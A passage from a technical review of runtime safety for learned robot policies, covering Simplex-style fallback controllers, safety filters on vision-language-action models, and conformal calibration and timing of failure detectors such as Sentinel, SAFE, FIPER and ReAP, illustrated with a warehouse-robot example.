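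In 15,000-second simulations using the same recordings of human movement, a controller using the conventional separation formula completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, and one version of the barrier filter completed 994. That version could leave its planned path to get around the person, which may be dangerous near shelves or other machines. A second version kept the arm within set limits around the path and cut the average deviation by 63%.

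The gain over the conventional rule is large, but it comes partly from trusting a camera to track people's movements. The prediction also assumes that a person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes. Parma and colleagues expect the 25 cm allowance to cover the resulting error. That seems reasonable for someone walking past, but less so for someone who trips and falls toward the arm.

### Keeping a checked way out

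The third method is the variant of Simplex in which the robot always has a stored, checked plan for reaching its safe state, so the region does not need to be mapped. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the proof and the conditions.

Suppose the robot is again 0.40 m from the shelf, and the policy outputs a command to drive on for 0.1 seconds. The fallback controller adds a stop to that command, and a trusted checker simulates the whole sequence. The robot would travel 0.10 m during the command and 0.25 m while stopping, which would leave 5 cm, so the checker stores the sequence and the robot carries out the command. At 0.30 m, the policy outputs the same command. The new sequence would also take 0.35 m, so the robot would hit the shelf. The checker rejects it, and the robot carries out the stop from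 the stored sequence, which halts it 5 cm from the shelf.

The safety proof assumes that the robot starts with a safe plan, such as staying where it is. At each step, the robot either switches to a new plan that the checker has found safe or continues with its current one. It therefore always has a safe plan, however bad the policy and the fallback controller are. The guarantee also holds if the checker doesn't finish in time, because the robot can use the stored plan.

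Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the policy stays in control the whole time if all its commands are recoverable and both the fallback controller and the checker are as good as possible. A poor fallback controller reduces the robot's working time but not its safety, because the checker rejects good commands when it has no recovery plan for them.

The proof assumes that the checker has an accurate model of the robot and that the last state of the plan is safe indefinitely. A wheeled robot can usually meet the second condition by standing still. An aircraft can't stop, so its plan might end in a circle that no other aircraft crosses.

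People complicate the check because they move after the robot makes its plan. The sequence in the example takes half a second, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time. The checker has to treat everywhere that person could reach as occupied, so the separation distance applies here too.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) distinguishes stopping along the intended path from steering away from it. Stopping along the path is easier to check because the robot has usually checked that space already. It should also make it easier for a learned policy to resume, because the robot is still in a position that fits the task. But it can't prevent a collision if someone is about to walk into the path and the robot has no room left to brake.

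### Simulated robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues tested robots crossing a circle and deliberately made both controllers unreliable by cutting the calculations short. With seven robots, the fallback controller at one point produced paths that crossed, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With 12 robots, the checker rejected ten plans. All 12 reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the minimum of 1.7.

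The second test used a detailed simulation of F-16s, again flying across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that condense a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. When these networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex used the same networks with a separation limit of 1,500 feet and kept three aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart and 15 aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

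In these runs, the checker compensated for unsafe controllers. The margins are tiny, though, because the method intervenes only when it has to. In the 15-aircraft run, a one-foot error in the model would have broken the limit. The limit therefore has to include a reserve for such errors.

Allowing for uncertainty took little computing time in the robot example. A laptop needed 1.5 to 2 milliseconds to calculate everywhere seven robots could end up, given errors in their measured positions or small disturbances. But those robots follow very simple equations. The F-16 simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, predicting one minute of flight would take about 16 seconds, far longer than the two seconds between decisions.

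### Thirty-four drone crashes

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER for much longer, flying a simulated drone between random points in a city for 104 hours and about 1,505 km. The fallback took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. The main controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time.

In all 34 crashes, the switching logic had selected the fallback controller, but the computer didn't run it soon enough. If the 109 takeovers don't include the crashes, as the description suggests, then about a quarter of the emergencies ended in a crash. The drone crashed on average once every three hours, in a simulation with no wind and with fixed obstacles whose positions it knew in advance.

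The proof is correct, but it assumes that the fallback runs on schedule, which the ordinary operating system in the test didn't ensure. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes, but they left that for later work. For the warehouse robot, this is a strong reason to run the switching logic and the fallback controller on the motion computer, where the policy can't take processing time from them. The engineers should also measure the delay between the decision to switch and the first braking command, under the heaviest load they can create.

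SOTER slowed the drone moderately. On a short course, the drone took 10 seconds with the fast, unsafe controller alone, 14 with SOTER and 24 with the safe controller alone.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same kind of rule to real fighter aircraft. It saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, less than two years after the Air Force began installing it. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. If that path would hit the ground, allowing for a buffer, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre. Because the system uses only this one manoeuvre, engineers could verify it in advance and pilots know what to expect.

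Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of the collision-avoidance system required it first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. They chose this order because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

To find out when an automatic pull-up is needless, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive toward the ground at various angles and speeds and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system takes over with less than 1.5 seconds left before recovery becomes impossible, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the takeover doesn't interfere with normal flying. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds.

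A warehouse could run a similar study in which workers walk toward the robot and press a button when they feel it should have slowed down. If they press it well before reaching the calculated distance, the robot may be safe but still frighten people. If they never press it before the robot stops, the margin may be too large.

The 2016 rescue shows that the system can work in the emergency it was built for. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%, which increased test pilots' trust. If this means that the system fails in two out of every hundred emergencies, its failure rate is 200 times the one in 10,000 that the warehouse robot's fallback needed in the earlier example. A 2% failure rate is still a great improvement for a pilot who would otherwise hit the ground, but it would be poor for a robot whose policy needs rescuing every hundred hours.

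A wheeled warehouse robot that loses its scanner should stop, but Auto GCAS must not take over when its own sensors fail. With a wrong reading of which way is up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

### Filters on learned policies

In 2026, several teams applied safety filters to the output of vision-language-action models (VLAs) and tested whether a robot arm could do its task without hitting other objects. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) compares a new filter, which protects several segments of the arm, with two existing filters, AEGIS and OSCBF, and with no filter.

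| Share of attempts | No filter | New filter | AEGIS | OSCBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.6% | 27.3% | 35.7% | 49.0% |
| Collision, counting only recorded contact with the hazard | 53.9% | 13.2% | 23.6% | 31.9% |
| Task completed without a collision | 29.4% | 50.4% | 44.9% | 41.9% |

The new filter more than halved collisions, and the policy completed its task about as often as before (61% of attempts, compared with 63%). This is good evidence that a robot can still be useful with a filter. But even by the narrower count, the arm touched the hazard in about one attempt in eight. Such a filter can reduce emergency stops, but people still need a separate stop to protect them.

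In theory, a filter that covers the whole arm and knows about every object should prevent all collisions. *VLPSA* (2026) tests such a filter in simulation and still finds collisions, some of which it attributes to the simulator. The simulator's collision shapes don't match the visible objects exactly, so it can record a contact where nothing visibly touches. The arm really overlapped an object in 89% of the collisions recorded without the filter and 41% of those recorded with it. Contact also disturbs the simulated arm, which may then stop following the filter's commands accurately and be pushed into a real collision.

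In the same tests, some attempts failed because the policy tried to pick up an object that the filter was keeping the arm away from. A mobile base rarely has this problem, but an arm has to touch what it picks up. The filter therefore needs to know which object is the target, and that information usually comes from the learned stack.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of the image the network is drawing on, to choose which object the safety filter removes from its list of obstacles at every step. This is convenient, but it lets the policy turn off its own protection. If the policy mistakes a worker's hand for the cup it should pick up, the filter stops protecting the hand. It would be safer to exempt the object only if a separate sensor has confirmed that it is not part of a person. The paper's moving obstacles are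 also fairly easy to avoid. The team made them slower than the arm so that a competent filter should succeed, but people's hands can move faster than the arm.

### When the calculation is wrong or doesn't apply

All these methods rely on a model of how the robot moves, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold if the real robot differs significantly from the model. Suppose the floor is wet and the warehouse robot brakes only half as hard as the model predicts. The fallback takes over at 0.30 m from the shelf as before, but the robot now needs 0.40 m to stop and hits the shelf at about 0.58 m/s. A heavier load or worn brakes could have the same effect.

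The usual remedy is to assume the worst plausible braking when calculating the separation distance. For a person walking toward the robot, that raises the distance from 1.09 m to 1.72 m, on dry floors as well as wet ones. The safety PLC can also measure the deceleration at every stop and lower the speed limit if the deceleration falls. This detects worn brakes well, but detects a puddle only after the robot has driven through it.

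A model also can't include an obstacle that the sensors haven't detected. If someone can step out from behind a shelf 0.6 m ahead, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s can't keep the 1.09 m it needs. It has to pass that corner at about 0.37 m/s, whether or not anyone is there. The designer can mark such corners on the map, but a pallet left in the aisle creates a new one. It is safer to treat the edge of the area the scanner can measure as a place where a person might appear. This rule slows the robot in cluttered aisles, a drawback that customers will notice.

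Separation distances and barrier functions based on positions cannot prevent every harm. Suppose someone asks a robot to fill a kettle and it pours in drain cleaner instead of water. The arm hits nobody, every joint stays within its limits, and the pouring motion is perfect, so neither method would stop it. The order of actions can also cause harm that these methods would not prevent, for instance if a robot switches on a stove before taking a plastic lid off the pan.

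*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) presents a learned filter meant to cover such cases, which takes the safety rule as a written instruction. Working from camera images, the general version kept the right order in 80% of attempts at one task and 64% at another. It intervened in about 69% of the second task's steps or attempts, and the robot never completed that task. On two tasks with a rule against collisions, the robot still collided in 46% and 72% of attempts. In some settings, the filter did better than no filter on order and collisions. But it is also a learned system and works from the same kind of images as the policy, so it can make the same mistakes.

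For harms like these, a designer can add monitors that check the policy for signs of failure, or ask a person to confirm risky steps. Storing the drain cleaner in a cupboard that the robot can't open is more reliable, because it makes the mistake impossible.

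## Detecting that the learned policy is failing

The warehouse robot can stay clear of people, keep to every speed limit and still fail at its task. It may crush a carton, leave a box hanging half off a shelf, or spend ten minutes trying to grasp something that isn't there. Separation distances and barrier functions don't prevent these failures. Some of them become dangerous later, since a box left hanging over an edge at head height can fall on the next person who walks past. The mistake is much easier to correct if it is caught while the gripper still holds the box.

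Learned policies fail often and in many ways. Vision-language-action models succeed at 80 to 90% of attempts on tasks from their training but only 30 to 60% on new ones, according to *SAFE* (2025). *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows one policy failing in half a dozen ways to put a square nut on a peg. The nut slips out of the gripper early or late, lands on the peg at various angles, or never leaves the table. Nobody can write a rule for every case, so researchers build failure detectors that look for general signs of trouble. A detector computes a failure score at every step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

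### Setting the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the robot keeps stopping for nothing. If it is too high, the detector misses real failures. Most recent detectors set it by conformal calibration, which needs only a set of successful rollouts. (A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit.)

Suppose engineers collect 19 successful rollouts from the warehouse robot. They run the detector on each one and record its highest score. Most of these peaks lie between 0.2 and 0.5, and the largest is 0.62, so they set the alarm to go off above 0.62.

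Now the robot completes another successful rollout under the same conditions, which makes 20 peaks in all. If nothing sets the new rollout apart from the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest peak. The new rollout causes a false alarm only if its peak is the largest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

Conformal methods need no assumptions about the model and very few about the data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so they suit a detector that is itself a neural network.

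With n successful rollouts, the same rule gives a bound of 1 in n + 1. Engineers with 99 rollouts could set the alarm at the largest peak for a bound of 1 in 100, or at the fifth largest for 1 in 20. The extra rollouts help even in the second case, because the bound holds only on average over all the sets of rollouts the engineers might have collected. With only 19 rollouts, there is about a one in seven chance that they were unusually smooth and that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%, compared with about one in 40 with 99.

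The guarantee depends on future rollouts resembling the calibration rollouts. A new box design or a broken ceiling light can end that resemblance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) identifies clutter and reworded instructions as other changes that make thresholds unreliable.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector that output random numbers could satisfy it and still miss about 95% of failures. As Agia (2026) points out in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a similar guarantee about catching failures would require a representative set of failed rollouts. Failures are too varied for anyone to be sure of having such a set.

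Many detectors use a threshold that changes during the rollout, because scores are normally higher at some moments than at others. A score of 0.4 may be ordinary while the gripper closes on a box but unusual while the robot drives down an empty aisle. Xu and colleagues split the successful rollouts into two groups. They average the first group's scores at each moment, then use the second group to work out how far scores normally rise above that average over a whole successful rollout. The threshold is the average plus this allowance. Because the allowance covers the whole rollout, the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

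Studies usually report the share of failed rollouts that the detector flags and the share of successful ones that it doesn't flag. The mean of the two is the balanced accuracy, which is about 50% for a detector that guesses at random.

### Four kinds of detector

| What the detector uses | Failure score | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images and joint positions | How unfamiliar they are | Mistakes in familiar scenes |
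| Successive or repeated action chunks | How much they disagree | A wrong plan that the policy sticks to |
| The policy's internal activity | Resemblance to earlier failures | Failures unlike those in its training data |
| Video and a description of the task | Whether a vision-language model judges that the task is progressing | Sudden failures, and details too small for the camera |

### Unfamiliar observations

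A novelty detector learns what the robot's camera images and joint positions are like when things go well, and scores how far the current ones differ. It needs no examples of failure. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, all built without such examples, in a framework they call FAIL-Detect.

Their best failure score comes from a network that learns to convert observations from successful demonstrations into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. Familiar observations produce outputs in the range normal for that noise, while unfamiliar ones tend to produce outputs much further from the centre. The score is the squared distance from the centre.

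The team tested the scores on four simulated tasks, including passing a hammer from one arm to another, under normal conditions and with the camera raised by 10 cm partway through. On real hardware, a pair of arms folded a towel or wiped up a spill. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team picked the best score for each setting after the test, while a designer has to choose one beforehand. The noise-based score was the most consistent, ranking among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and nine of 12 on hardware.

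Suppose a warehouse robot succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts and the detector is right 74% of the time for successes and failures alike. It would flag about 15 of the 20 failures and interrupt about 21 of the 80 successes, so most of its alarms would be false. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a short pause, but not if somebody has to walk over to the robot each time.

The alarms often matched a visible event, such as the nut slipping from the gripper or a towel fold going wrong. This makes them easy to interpret, but by then the slip has already happened. For example, if a policy closes the gripper a centimetre short of a box in a familiar aisle, the images look familiar until the gripper comes up empty. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

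False alarms are at least as common as missed failures, because many unfamiliar scenes are harmless. In one of Agia's tests, robots closed boxes of unusual sizes. Three detectors based on image similarity raised a false alarm in every successful attempt.

### Disagreement among action chunks

Many policies use random numbers to generate each action chunk, so the same image can lead to a different chunk each time. In familiar situations, successive chunks should still be consistent with each other. If the policy starts to steer left around a pillar and half a second later plans to go right, the robot may hit the pillar.

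Successive chunks can be compared because they usually overlap. According to *FailureSpot* (2026), π0, a widely used VLA, outputs 50 motions and executes five before it computes the next chunk, so the two chunks have 45 moments in common. OpenVLA, another VLA, outputs one motion at a time, so its outputs don't overlap. The warehouse robot's chunks don't overlap either if it executes each one to the end. To allow a comparison, it would have to replan sooner or compute several chunks from the same image.

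The fullest account of this approach is in Agia's thesis, which describes Sentinel, a system from 2024. A policy may have two good options and pick between them at random, so comparing one chunk with the next isn't enough. Instead, Sentinel samples a batch of chunks at each step, 256 in one configuration. It measures how much the spread of planned motions has changed since the previous step and adds up these changes over the rollout. If half the samples go left and half go right at both steps, the spread hasn't changed and the score stays low. The threshold comes from 50 successful rollouts in simulation and ten on a real robot.

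In a simulated task where two mobile robots had to close a box together, the consistency score flagged 99% of failures and 6% of successes. With the boxes of unusual sizes, it flagged 7% of successes, while the image-similarity detectors had flagged all of them. On a task with several good ways to push a block into place, the score's balanced accuracy was above 90%.

The method misses failures when the policy is consistently wrong. If the warehouse robot's policy settles on the red box instead of the blue one, its chunks still agree with one another as the robot heads to the wrong shelf. In tests where the policy mostly stalled, drifted away or otherwise made no progress, the consistency score flagged only 44% of failures.

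Sampling is also slow. Xu and colleagues needed 1.45 seconds per step to compute the score from 256 samples, while their own score took at most 0.04 seconds. Large VLAs make this worse. *SAFE* reports that computing ten chunks instead of one made π0 take about 1.5 times as long and a related model, π0-FAST, 2.2 times as long, which delays all of the robot's responses.

### Asking whether the task is progressing

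To catch failures that the consistency check misses, Sentinel adds a vision-language model (VLM), a general-purpose network that answers questions about images and video. The VLM receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It reasons through what the robot has done, then classifies the robot as working normally or failing. The elapsed time matters because a slow robot halfway through a task can look like a stuck one.

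The VLM needs video. When OpenAI's GPT-4o received only a single image in the box-closing test, it classified every rollout as a failure. With video, it correctly classified 91% of the successes and 77% of the failures. It tended to miss erratic motions, which can be hard to see on video, and did better when the robot stalled or wandered off.

Running both detectors and accepting an alarm from either raised the share of flagged failures from 44% to 93% in the tests where the policy made no progress. False alarms rose by seven percentage points. Agia then tried the combination on a real mobile robot that pushed a chair into place:

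| Detector | Failures flagged | Successes left alone | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| VLM | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.6 s |

This is encouraging, but ten failures is a very small sample. With no misses in ten failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With one false alarm in ten successes, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 40%.

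GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia argues that this delay is acceptable because a robot that makes no progress seldom needs an immediate response, and the faster consistency score handles erratic motion. This argument holds for a stalled arm in an empty aisle, but it is weaker for a robot that is steadily doing the wrong thing, such as pouring drain cleaner into a kettle, because the robot could fill the kettle in 14 seconds.

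VLMs have improved a great deal since 2024, but detecting failure may no longer require a large model. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) estimates progress with a small add-on network. This network separated successes from failures about as well as Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model that was trained on a wide range of robot data and then trained further on successes and failures. The small network also takes far less compute to run.

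### The policy's internal activity

*SAFE* tests whether a policy's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while turning images into motion, can be used to detect that an attempt is failing. It plotted the activations of the policy π0-FAST on ten simulated household tasks, and the failing rollouts clustered in one region regardless of the task. In one example, the activations moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

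The detector is a small network of one or two layers that receives the activations of the policy's last layer and outputs a failure score. Unlike the novelty detectors, it learns from both successful and failed rollouts, and one detector works for many tasks. It adds less than a millisecond per step, under 1% of the time the policy needs.

The usual measure for this kind of detector is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. To test whether the detector generalizes, the team held back some tasks from its training:

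| Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of four settings | 81% | 78% |
| Real robot arm | 87% | 64% |

The real-robot test used 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task, and held out three tasks at a time. Its result is more relevant to a buyer, and 64% is a weak basis for stopping a robot. The team suspects that failures on the real tasks were too diverse to share a common pattern. The other methods did worse on the new tasks, so the weak result may reflect the difficulty of the problem more than the quality of this detector.

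Differences in rollout length could easily have made the simulated tests misleading. The simulator ends a rollout as soon as the task succeeds but lets failures run to the time limit, so a detector could have told the two apart perfectly from elapsed time alone. The team prevented this by cutting all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest. In one setting, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the very first step. It can't have detected a mistake by then, so it had probably learned which starting positions tend to end badly. This could let the robot ask for help before it moves.

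The false-alarm guarantee weakened on new tasks. The team calibrated the thresholds on familiar tasks, and in three of five settings the false-alarm rate on new tasks exceeded the chosen limit. Every other method also exceeded the limit in at least some settings. VLAs are attractive because they can attempt tasks they weren't prepared for, but the calibration no longer applies to those tasks.

Some of the training labels in *SAFE* are also wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that picks up a carrot properly and then misses the bowl. *SAFE* labels every step of that rollout as a failure, including the good grasp. Park and colleagues instead train their detector to find the steps that set a failed rollout apart from successful ones.

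Like the policy's own confidence, this score also depends on layers that may already represent a worker as a box.

### Requiring two signs at once

Novelty detectors raise too many alarms in unfamiliar but harmless scenes. A policy's chunks can also vary during a good attempt, for instance because the people who recorded the training data did the task in different ways. FIPER, the method introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), therefore raises an alarm only when both the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's motions are uncertain.

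To measure novelty, FIPER passes the policy's encoding of the camera image through two networks. The first has fixed random weights. The second learns to match the first's output on observations from successful rollouts. The novelty score is the difference between the two outputs, which is larger for observations unlike those in those rollouts.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER computes a batch of chunks from the same image, divides the range of planned positions into bins, and calculates the entropy of their distribution across the bins. The entropy is low when the positions fall into a few bins and high when they spread over many. If half of the chunks pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the positions fill two tight groups of bins and the entropy stays low. Their variance would be high, which would wrongly suggest that the policy was uncertain.

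FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps. Sentinel uses a total over the whole rollout. Römer and colleagues found that such a total detects failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer, so it raises the alarm late.

They tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, calibrating it with 50 successful rollouts in simulation and ten on the real robots. They also tried raising an alarm when either sign appeared alone. In the table below, a fixed threshold is the kind used in the 19-rollout example, and the alarm time is a share of the longest permitted rollout.

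| Signs required | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes left alone | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Fixed | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Both | Band that covers the whole rollout | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both | Separate for each moment | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Either | Fixed | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either | Separate for each moment | 100% | 5% | 2% |

The main result is in the third row, a balanced accuracy of 78%, the best of any method in the study. But this method interrupts about one successful attempt in three, and the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover its kind of threshold. This is because false alarms add up over a rollout. If a successful rollout independently has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold at each of 20 moments, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The team also chose the type of threshold by its performance in these same tests, so a new user should expect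 somewhat worse results.

Even the fixed threshold flagged 13% of successes, above the team's target of 1 to 10%. This is consistent with the mathematics, because the tests included altered objects that the calibration rollouts lacked. Ten calibration rollouts also can't support a bound below 1 in 11, which is too high for the stricter targets.

In the table, requiring both signs prevents many needless stops but misses more failures. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either sign alone, and using the fixed threshold, when a failure could endanger people or damage something expensive.

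### Matching the response to the alarm

A detector this imprecise is still useful if responding to its alarms takes little time. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), whose monitor also predicts what a proposed chunk will lead to, lists the options that a timely warning leaves open: the robot can stop, plan again, switch to a fallback or ask a person. Suppose the warehouse robot completes 200 successful deliveries a day and its detector gives a false alarm in one of every 20, or ten a day. If each false alarm causes a two-second pause, the robot loses 20 seconds a day. If each requires a minute of a remote operator's time, a fleet of 30 robots takes up five hours of it a day. If each triggers a full stop and someone needs five minutes to reach and restart the robot, every robot stands idle for 50 minutes a day.

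A reasonable scheme for the warehouse robot would be:

| Alarm | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The scene is unfamiliar but the chunks agree | Pause and look again | The policy may cope, and glare or a passing cart may clear |
| The chunks disagree | Pause at once; hold and ask if it happens again | The arm could hit something within a second |
| The policy's internal activity resembles a failure | Hold and ask | The score doesn't identify what is wrong |
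| The task isn't progressing | Hold and ask | There is usually time, and another try may repeat the mistake |
| Any of these, with unexplained contact or a load above someone | Stop | A wrong guess could injure someone |

To pause, the main computer signals the fallback side to hold position, discards the rest of the chunk and takes a new image. The robot resumes with a new chunk only if the score has dropped. A new image helps when the first was blurred or something briefly blocked the view. It helps less when the scene hasn't changed, because the policy will probably make the same mistake. After two pauses in one rollout, the robot should therefore hold position and request help. Backing up a little before taking the new image gives the policy a different view, but the robot should do this only if the path behind is clear and the gripper isn't caught on anything.

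In the last row, "stop" means that the fallback controller takes over and picks a safe state from its own list. After contact, that may not be a simple freeze. A humanoid has to keep balancing and a drone has to keep hovering even during a pause, so engineers need to check that the robot can do this from any state it might be in when the alarm goes off.

One score can have two thresholds. The robot might pause at a low threshold, where false alarms are frequent but cause little disruption, and call a person only at a much higher one. Each threshold needs its own calibration, and the guarantee for the higher one requires more rollouts. To bound needless calls at one in 200 successful deliveries, or about one a day, the engineers need at least 199 successful rollouts.

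### No power to veto

Like the rest of the learned software, a failure detector may request a stop but must never cancel or delay one.

Suppose the scanner's distance rule fails to stop the robot in one of 10,000 emergencies. If a detector that flags 91% of failures can also trigger a stop, the robot fails to stop in at most one of 10,000. If the robot stops only when the rule and the detector agree, it fails to stop in at least 900 of 10,000. Both limits hold whether or not the rule and the detector tend to fail together. The real number of missed stops could be higher than 900, because FIPER's 91% refers to failed tasks, and a detector may be much worse at recognizing danger to a person. In FIPER's own results with the fixed threshold, requiring both signs for an alarm lowers the share of failures flagged from 93% to 59%.

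Shrinking the scanner's protective zone or waiting an extra half second to stop whenever the failure score is low would have much the same effect as letting the failure detector overrule the scanner, which few engineers would do explicitly.

The watchdog should also cover the detectors, because one of them can crash while the policy keeps running. The main computer can send each detector's latest score with the next motion, and the robot should pause if a score is missing or comes from an old image.

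## Whether the alarm comes in time

A failure detector can correctly flag a failed rollout but do so too late to be useful, for example after the gripper has let go of the box. If a study reports only the share of failed rollouts that were flagged, a late alarm counts the same as one that comes in time.

### Measuring how early an alarm comes

Balanced accuracy doesn't measure how early an alarm comes, so researchers also report a mean detection time. For each failed rollout, they divide the time of the first alarm by the length of the rollout, so an alarm halfway through scores 0.5. A missed failure scores 1, as if the alarm had come at the end.

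Time-weighted accuracy combines timing and false alarms in one number:

½ × [(1/F) × Σ(1 − tᵢ/Tᵢ) + Q/S]

F is the number of failed rollouts, S is the number of successful ones, and Q is the number of those without a false alarm. The sum covers the failures the detector flagged. For each of these, tᵢ is the time of the first alarm and Tᵢ is the length of the rollout. Because a missed failure counts as 1 in the mean detection time D, the formula simplifies to ½ × [(1 − D) + Q/S].

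Suppose engineers run a detector on ten failed and ten successful rollouts. It flags eight of the failures, each halfway through, and gives a false alarm on one of the successes, so its balanced accuracy is 85%. With the two missed failures counted as detected at the end of the rollout, the mean detection time is (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 10, or 0.6 of a rollout. Time-weighted accuracy replaces the detection rate of 0.8 with 1 − 0.6, which gives ½ × (0.4 + 0.9), or 65%.

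A detector would score 100% on this scale only if it raised the alarm at the first instant of every failed rollout, when usually nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Early alarms and accurate ones

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues used these measures to compare their monitor, ReAP, with up to eight others. ReAP has two parts, an image detector and a predictor. The detector condenses the current camera images into a short list of numbers and computes a risk score from it. The predictor uses this list and the action chunk that the policy has just proposed to estimate the list after the next few motions (ten for most policies, one for OpenVLA). The detector's last layer then scores the predicted list. ReAP raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold, so the alarm can come before the robot makes the motion.

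The comparison covers four simulated settings. OpenVLA and π0 attempted LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. π0.5, the successor to π0, and another policy, Fast-WAM, each attempted eight tasks from RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The last two columns below, inferred from the published averages, show how many failures each detector flagged and how many successes it interrupted. RND is a novelty detector like the one inside FIPER, and Diff-DAgger measures the policy's uncertainty about its motions.

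| Policy (success rate) | Detector | Balanced accuracy | Mean detection time | Failures flagged | Successes interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (53.6%) | ReAP | 77.0% | 0.33 | 81% | 27% |
| | FIPER | 80.8% | 0.81 | 68% | 7% |
| π0 (80.4%) | ReAP | 86.5% | 0.40 | 78% | 5% |
| | RND | 87.4% | 0.41 | 84% | 9% |
| | Diff-DAgger | 53.1% | 0.16 | 99% | 93% |
| π0.5 (48.4%) | ReAP | 78.5% | 0.31 | 86% | 29% |
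| | FIPER | 81.5% | 0.49 | 85% | 22% |
| Fast-WAM (66.6%) | ReAP | 77.9% | 0.59 | 66% | 11% |
| | Sentinel's consistency score | 50.6% | 0.27 | 77% | 76% |

The detectors that raised alarms earliest were nearly useless. Diff-DAgger had a mean detection time of 0.16 on π0, but it also raised an alarm in 93% of the successful rollouts, so its early alarms in the failed ones are little evidence that it could recognize failure.

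FIPER had the best balanced accuracy on OpenVLA, but its alarms came late. Among the failures it caught, its average alarm came about 73% of the way through the rollout, compared with 17% for ReAP. However, ReAP raised almost four times as many false alarms. A designer whose robot only pauses briefly after an alarm would probably prefer ReAP, while one who has to send a person each time might prefer FIPER. ReAP had the highest time-weighted accuracy in all four settings, but that score weights failures and successes equally, which may not match how much each matters in practice.

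ReAP's early alarms seem to come more from how Liu and colleagues labelled the training data than from predicting future motions. They labelled the frames of a failed rollout with a value that rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, instead of marking every frame as a failure. On OpenVLA, this change alone moved the image detector's mean detection time from 0.95 to 0.45. But on π0, predicting ten motions ahead instead of one left the predictor's mean detection time at 0.46.

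The labels also affect how fair the comparison is. Liu and colleagues trained SAFE, the detector that reads the policy's internal activity, on the same rising labels. On OpenVLA, this lowered the balanced accuracy of one version of SAFE from 79.7% to 68.7% and made its mean detection time earlier, from 0.93 to 0.64. With its usual labels, SAFE would have been more accurate than ReAP, but its alarms would have come far too late.

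On a real pair of robot arms, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. The policy succeeded in 60%, 75% and 50% of attempts, respectively. Each test had only 40 rollouts, so the plate result is based on about ten failures. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate monitor for each task, which would hardly be practical for a robot with hundreds of tasks.

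Computing time was a minor part of the delay. The image detector needs about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67. FIPER and Sentinel's consistency score take about 220 milliseconds because they sample many chunks, and Diff-DAgger takes 780. At 1.0 m/s, the warehouse robot would travel 1 cm while the image detector runs and 78 cm while Diff-DAgger runs.

### When the mistake happens

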